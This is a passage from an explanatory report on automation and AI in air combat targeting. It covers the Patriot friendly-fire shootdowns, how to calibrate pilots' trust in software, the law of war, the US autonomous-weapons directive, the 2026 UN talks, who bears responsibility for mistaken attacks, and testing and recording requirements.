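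The Navy jet's shootdown cannot be reconstructed as fully as the Tornado's, and we cannot say whether the operators trusted the computer too much. The military took more than 20 months to release the findings. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes an official who said that the head of Central Command had asked for a review of them.

Two batteries made the same mistake. If both applied the same classification rules to the same flight path, their agreement was a poor cross-check.

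The official findings also differ on the crews' conduct. Stricter obedience to procedures might have saved White, but the Tornado's attackers had obeyed theirs.

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later examined Patriot's overall performance. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised the poor performance of identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. MIT Technology Review reports that the United States had deployed 40 batteries and its partners another 22, more than the threat required. The extra batteries increased the risk of friendly aircraft being mistaken for missiles.

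The Patriot crew already made the decision to fire on the Tornado, so a larger human role would not have been enough. The crew also needed information that could show the computer was wrong, and the skill to use it. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army acknowledged that 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' situation-awareness skills decline, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

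The identification problem was already familiar. The Board called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled by the lack of a lasting fix, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

### What carries over to a cockpit

Patriot operators did not have to fly, and they were defending a fixed position. A fighter crew has less attention to spare, but it can turn away from a threat, look outside or point another sensor at it, as Hester did with her targeting pod. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable way to look at the aircraft.

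Three of the problems in the Tornado shootdown could easily occur in a cockpit. A fighter's software also uses criteria chosen before the mission, which may suit a different enemy. Any system that treats silence as a sign of an enemy can classify a friendly aircraft with broken equipment as hostile. A pilot trained to act quickly on a warning may approve it without a separate reason to believe it. The F-35's experimental AI identification is vulnerable to this last problem if the pilot has only the same radio signal as the AI.

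Learned software would make the cause of a misclassification harder to find. Investigators could read Patriot's classification criteria and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network has no such list, so investigators would have to test it with many similar flight paths to work out what it had mistaken for a sign of a missile.

Misidentification still leads to friendly fire. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser escorting an aircraft carrier shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18Fs, as The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports. The shootdown alone does not show that the cruiser's crew relied too much on automation, because people can misidentify an aircraft without a computer's help.

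### Why experiments and accidents give different answers

Vogl and colleagues could link the loss of awareness to forced handoffs because the same aviators did the same kind of work with voluntary ones. Investigators of the Tornado shootdown can identify plausible causes but cannot measure how much each one mattered, because they cannot rerun the flight with a better-trained Patriot crew or a working radio link.

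The software failure rates in experiments are less realistic. Scielzo and Lin gave each participant 20 recommendations, half of which were wrong. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes another experiment, in which 13 experienced fighter pilots each monitored four drones in six scenarios, and four of the scenarios included a faulty drone. People who see errors this often have good reason to look for them, but a crew whose system has worked for months may have stopped looking.

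Accidents have real stakes, but they reveal only the errors that nobody caught. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles in 2003. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 targets, of which 18% were friendly. That proportion is alarming, but it does not measure over-reliance. The same two shootdowns could have happened if crews had corrected the computer 50 times and failed twice, or if they had had only two chances to correct it and missed both. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know how many friendly aircraft Patriot mislabelled but its crews spared.

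### Remedies for misplaced trust

A display can show the software's confidence. Taylor cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which people calibrated their trust better when they saw the system's confidence change over time than when they knew only its overall reliability. Okamura and Yamada found that a warning shown only when people's trust seemed wrong also helped.

Taylor's team tried the idea in a virtual-reality dogfight, with symbols in a head-mounted display. One showed whether the agent was on the offensive or the defensive, and another gave its chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate reliably. The agent also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a rate people could follow.

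The bigger weakness is that software can report high confidence in a wrong answer. In Scielzo and Lin's study, the bad advice came from the confidence display itself. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria, so a confidence score based on them would probably have been high. Confidence displays therefore help mainly in cases the software rates as doubtful.

The Army aviators' results are a good reason not to fill a cockpit with explanations. A short reason, such as "no reply to identification signal", might still help if the pilot can call it up when needed. Longer explanations belong in training, where pilots have time to read and question them. Even there, most participants in the study by Bowers and colleagues found the agent's exact formulas too complicated to use during the game, but knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses helped them divide the work.

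**Training with planted errors.** If software makes one mistake in 1,000 uses, a crew has about a 90% chance of seeing none in its first 100. A simulator can present mistakes much more often. The British inquiry's finding about false alarms is a strong reason to train this way, and Patriot crews could have practised on simulated friendly aircraft with failed identification equipment. None of the experiments described here tested whether such practice helps crews catch errors months later, and too many planted errors could teach them to reject good advice. Instructors would need to include plenty of correct warnings and score crews on both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice.

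**Independent cross-checks** are the remedy that best fits the causes of the Tornado's loss. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft exchange an identification signal with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure. Either measure could have alerted the crew to the fault while they still had time to follow the procedure for it. A link to headquarters would have given the Patriot crew separate evidence about who was flying in the area.

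A cross-check needs a different source of information, because a second code sent through the same broken equipment may fail too. The check also takes time, and an enemy may jam the link it depends on. In a fighter, the second source could be another sensor, a wingman or a weapon systems officer, but the wingman or officer would need information other than the computer's label and permission to hold fire.

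## Rules and responsibility for the use of force

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, killing two British airmen, obeyed its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a crew may use force. What the rules permit therefore matters, as well as whether people follow them. An American or British pilot with AI aboard must follow the law of war, national policy on autonomous weapons and the rules of engagement for the operation. Governments usually keep rules of engagement secret, but the law and much of the policy are public.

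### Three duties under the law of war

The fullest statement of the law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Britain has joined it. The United States has not, but accepts the core of these three duties as binding:

- **Distinction.** Attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
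- **Precaution.** Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

In air combat, distinction mostly means telling a military aircraft from an airliner, while proportionality and precaution depend on who and what is below the aircraft. In April 2024, an F-15E crew correctly identified a drone but gave up a second shot at it because of the people below. Software that only classifies aircraft would not take those people into account.

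The treaty requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. Somebody must be able to make the necessary judgements before the weapon is used, but the treaty does not require a person to approve each shot. The principle of distinction protects civilians, not friendly forces. The loss of the Tornado was a failure of identification, and rules of engagement and safety procedures are the main way to prevent such losses.

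### What the American directive requires

US policy is set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It covers armed aircraft with or without a crew. Designers must make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use it. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

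| Class | Who selects the target | Possible example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A pilot picks an enemy aircraft and the missile guides itself to it | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The system, while an operator can stop it | A jet shoots at incoming missiles unless the pilot intervenes | Yes, with exceptions for defence |
| Other autonomous | The system | A drone hunts for radars after losing its link | Yes |

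Just Security, an online law and policy journal, matches the semi-autonomous class roughly to a human in the loop, and the operator-supervised class to a human on the loop. The match is only rough because a semi-autonomous weapon's software may find, track, identify and rank targets and choose when to fire, as long as an operator has selected the target.

The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A type of aircraft does not count as a group. A drone is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon when a pilot tells it to attack "those four jets", but an autonomous one when the pilot tells it to attack any jet of that type.

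The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed aircraft against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. The exemption clearly covers defence against an incoming missile. It is much harder to apply to an enemy fighter with a pilot inside, and attacking that fighter before it has fired would be harder still to justify as local defence.

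### Judgement is not the same as approval

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although a Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under it (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Congressional Research Service states in its *Defense Primer* (2026) that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. It explains in a separate note (2026) that a person can meet the directive's requirement for human judgment by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

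"Appropriate" is also open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase from the 2012 version without resolving its ambiguities. A flexible standard has some merit, because releasing decoys and attacking an aircraft near an airliner route need different amounts of human attention. But a pilot cannot tell from the phrase alone how much checking is enough.

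The 2023 text of the directive may already have been replaced. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline for the update fell in September. Senator Gallego (2026) objected that 90 days might be too short to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by software that only recommends targets.

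A Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but it would still leave open what level of judgement is appropriate.

In 2022 the British Ministry of Defence used different wording, calling for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepted that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand, so British policy also does not require human approval for every shot. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. Pilots from different countries could therefore fly together with different permissions for their drones.

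### The UN talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The draft also recognised that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed this in *Box V* (2026).

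The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries had agreed on the definition.

On 21 November, a review conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any one member could have blocked the text.

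The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted the outcome. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. Under the position the ICRC first set out in 2021, the restrictions would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and would require a person able to intervene in time.

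An enemy fighter is a military object, even with a person inside, so a system that attacks it might fall under the proposed restrictions rather than the proposed ban on targeting people. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could still apply if nobody could adequately foresee what a learned agent would do. These proposals do not yet bind pilots, who remain subject to the existing law of war.

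### One engagement under three kinds of permission

Suppose a pilot leads an uncrewed wingman armed with missiles. The wingman's radar detects four aircraft closing at 1,000 knots. By the time its software has labelled all four hostile, they are 50 kilometres away. One is a friendly jet with a broken transponder, returning close to an enemy formation. If the wingman has to fire by the time they are 20 kilometres away, the pilot has about 58 seconds to review the labels.

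**The pilot approves each target.** The pilot has nearly 15 seconds for each contact, enough time to ask a battle manager whether any friendly aircraft are returning on that route, which could save the friendly jet. If the pilot presses "approve" four times because the display shows four hostile symbols, the friendly jet is lost even with a human in the loop. Selecting all four as one group would be quicker, but a single mistake about which aircraft belong to the group would then be enough to lose the jet.

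**The pilot authorises a class of targets in advance.** Ten minutes earlier, the pilot gave the wingman permission to attack any fighter it labelled hostile within a marked area. The friendly jet was not in that area then. The pilot based the permission on what they knew at the time, and it becomes less reliable as aircraft move.

For illustration, suppose friendly aircraft stray into the area at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one enters within t minutes is:

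1 − e^(−t ÷ 30)

This gives 28% for a ten-minute permission and 6% for a two-minute one. If the software labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, the drone would attack about three friendly aircraft over a thousand ten-minute permissions. Short permissions reduce the danger, but the pilot has to keep renewing them, which uses some of the attention the drone was meant to save.

**The system fires unless the pilot vetoes it.** The wingman announces each target, counts down five seconds and fires. Pilots in the IMPACT simulator needed longer than that on average just to find a threat, so five seconds would rarely be enough to check one properly. A pilot who already knew about the returning jet could stop the shot, but if the pilot was too busy to respond, the wingman would treat the silence as permission, as at level 4 of the Cognitive Cockpit.

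| | Approves each target | Authorises a class | Can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilot knows | The label on each contact and the results of any check | The expected traffic, but not which aircraft will arrive | What the display shows during the countdown |
| What the pilot can change | Refuse any target | Narrow the limits or, while the link works, cancel permission | Stop a shot if there is time |
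| What the pilot can answer for | Approving without a reasonable check | Setting limits too wide or failing to cancel them | Choosing this mode in the wrong conditions, or ignoring a visible mistake |
| Class in the US directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised if the pilot can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous |

Of these arrangements, only individual approval has the pilot decide about the friendly jet itself. With advance authorisation, the pilot can fairly be held responsible for the boundaries but not for an identification made minutes later. Responsibility for the identification moves towards the people who tested the software and allowed its use.

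### Whether a faster opponent makes approval impossible

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage warning that the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". As an argument against human approval, this needs four premises:

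1. An opponent that does not wait for approval will fire sooner.
2. Firing sooner gives it an important advantage.
3. A person cannot recover the lost time by approving earlier.
4. The advantage of speed outweighs the mistakes that approval would prevent.

The first premise is usually true, but the advantage depends on which decision is being made. Judging by the review windows given earlier, a pilot has no time to approve decoys against a missile seconds away, but may have most of a minute to identify a contact at long range. If the pilot waits five seconds at a closing speed of 1,000 knots, the two aircraft get 2.6 kilometres closer. That can still matter when both fighters have similar missiles, because the pilot who fires second may have to turn away and stop guiding their own missile.

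The third premise is the weakest. A pilot can identify and select an enemy flight at 50 kilometres and let the software choose when to fire, whether at 30 kilometres or during a later dogfight. The directive allows this even for a semi-autonomous weapon. The pilot has already made the slower judgement about identity, and the software keeps its full advantage in timing. Early selection does not help when an aircraft appears without warning at short range, or when too many contacts arrive at once for anyone to review them all.

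Whether speed outweighs misidentification depends on numbers that change from one mission to another. As a rough guide, a check is worth the delay if:

q × r × F > d × A

Here q is the chance that the "hostile" label is wrong, r is the share of wrong labels the check would catch, and F is the harm from shooting down the wrong aircraft. On the other side, d is how much the delay raises the chance of losing one's own aircraft, and A is the harm from that loss.

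When half the contacts were enemies, about 5% of the hostile labels from the classifier described earlier were wrong. A check that catches 80% of those errors would correct 4% of all hostile labels (q × r). If attacking a contact that isn't an enemy is as bad as being shot down, the check is worth making unless it adds more than four percentage points to the risk of being shot down. When only 2% of contacts were enemies, 72% of the hostile labels were wrong, and the same check would be worth almost any delay.

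An uncrewed wingman has no crew to lose, so A is smaller and the drone can often wait longer than a crewed jet. This weakens the case for making drones the first aircraft to fire without approval. The calculation leaves out what an enemy might do after getting past the drone, which could be decisive if the enemy is carrying a bomb towards a city.

Supporters of faster automation reasonably reply that a drone that always needs human approval cannot fire once an enemy jams its link. Human approval also does not prevent every mistake, since a person approved the shot at the Tornado. If tests showed that software identified aircraft more accurately than pilots under pressure, requiring a pilot's decision could cause more friendly and civilian deaths than it prevented.

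Those who want to keep human control reply that an opponent's speed does not alter the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Also, while one pilot may misidentify one aircraft, a fault in a shared model can cause the same error in every jet that carries it before anyone notices. The Red Cross's proposed limits on area, duration and targets address this problem by restricting how much damage an error can do, even when no one has time to approve a shot. They would let a machine respond quickly to an incoming missile without permitting it to search a region for enemies.

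The April doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone would raise "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI choosing targets, but only if people were confident that it would use violence where they intended. Speed would make such systems useful, but it would not give people that confidence.

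### Who answers when the pilot could not intervene

The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. This does not settle which person should answer for a particular mistake.

A pilot who had only two seconds to stop an unexpected shot, and failed, is usually not to blame. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some legal systems recklessness. The pilot may still be at fault for an earlier choice, such as switching to veto mode near a civilian air route.

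An unconscious pilot cannot be held responsible for the shot. A blackout in a hard turn lasts, on average, about twice as long as the five-second countdown, so a system that treats silence as consent would then fire with no human on the loop. The safer rule is to withdraw permission for attacks unless there is a recent sign that the pilot is alert, such as a control input. The aircraft could still pull away from the ground, release decoys and evade missiles.

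The **commander** may have chosen the area, accepted the risk or sent a pilot who lacked training. US commanders must use a system only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval, so a commander who sends a drone tested over open sea into busy airspace has made an identifiable mistake. The legal doctrine of command responsibility can make a commander answerable for crimes that subordinates commit, but it is hard to apply to software, which cannot commit a crime.

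A developer may be responsible if it hid a known fault or tested badly. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military contractors from many design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. This protection is harder to apply to a learned agent, because a specification can state the required performance but not every behaviour the agent will acquire in training.

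Developers also have limited control over how the military uses their software. According to AP, the AI company Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the company must allow any lawful use. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the government insists on that control, it should also accept more responsibility for the version it chooses to use.

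Under international law, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and it may owe compensation for an unlawful attack. State responsibility is the most dependable form of responsibility when a pilot was unconscious, because it does not require proof of what anyone was thinking. But the state can pay compensation without identifying who approved inadequate testing, and the payment may do little to prevent the next mistake.

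Some writers describe a "responsibility gap" in which a machine causes harm and no person is sufficiently to blame. The Tornado case shows that a similar gap can appear even when a person gives approval and the software follows hand-written rules. The British inquiry found eight contributing factors, and US Central Command found no negligence. Machine-learned software could widen the gap by making it harder to trace an error to a human decision. Air forces can narrow it by naming, before each mission, who set the limits, who accepted the test results and who can cancel permission to fire.

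### What tests must show before and after an update

Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the officials who review it under the directive must verify several things:

- With the actual displays and training, operators and commanders can exercise appropriate judgement.
- The weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it.
- Engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.
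- Someone is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures.
- Lawyers have reviewed whether it complies with the law.

The system must also finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but doesn't specify an error rate. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake. Flight tests can't easily supply that many, as the 27 intercepts in HAVE HEAT suggest. Simulations can, but they count as evidence only if they include the broken transponders, misleading signals and unusual flight paths that cause errors in practice.

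An update can invalidate some of this evidence. Engineers who change one line in a hand-written rule can often work out which decisions it affects. Retraining a neural network may alter thousands of internal values at once, so a change meant to improve its response to one radar may also affect its response to another.

A higher average score can hide new errors introduced by an update. Suppose the old version gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right. The new version corrects 30 of the old errors but makes 20 new ones, which raises the score to 960. If the new errors all involve friendly jets with broken transponders, the update has made the weapon more dangerous. Testers therefore need to run both versions on the same cases and examine every case where the new one does worse.

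The directive requires testing after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The Department of Defense also wants AI weapons to be quick to reprogram with new data, which is harder when every change must be tested. Engineers retrained the F-35's experimental identification model within minutes. If a similar model selected targets, officials would have to decide whether each new version differed enough to need another senior review.

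Recent policy on anti-drone weapons favours speed. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes an October 2026 memorandum under which the services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for unchanged equipment. If air forces applied the same rule to learned agents, they would have to treat a retrained agent as changed until tests showed otherwise, because any new risk might not be visible without testing.

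### Records for an investigation

Investigators of a mistaken attack would need to establish what the software received, what it told the pilot and what the pilot could still have done. A recorder should therefore keep:

- the original sensor data and identification signals, not only the final label
- the software version, its training data and the test results for that version
- each track's possible identities and their probabilities over time
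- what appeared on the display, and when
- the permission in force, who gave it and when it was due to expire
- the pilot's commands, the acceleration and any sign of unconsciousness
- the state of the data link and every intervention by a safety monitor

The Pentagon already has a comparable rule for software development. Since September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers programmers' tools, but an accident investigator would need the same information about the model running in the aircraft.

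Investigators with the exact software version and inputs could replay the engagement and change one thing at a time, such as restoring the missing transponder reply, to see whether the software would still have fired. They should use the same type of processor, because tiny differences between processors sometimes reversed the result of a fight for Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent. An uncrewed wingman may be shot down or fall into the sea after firing, so it should send the most important records to another aircraft while it still has a link.
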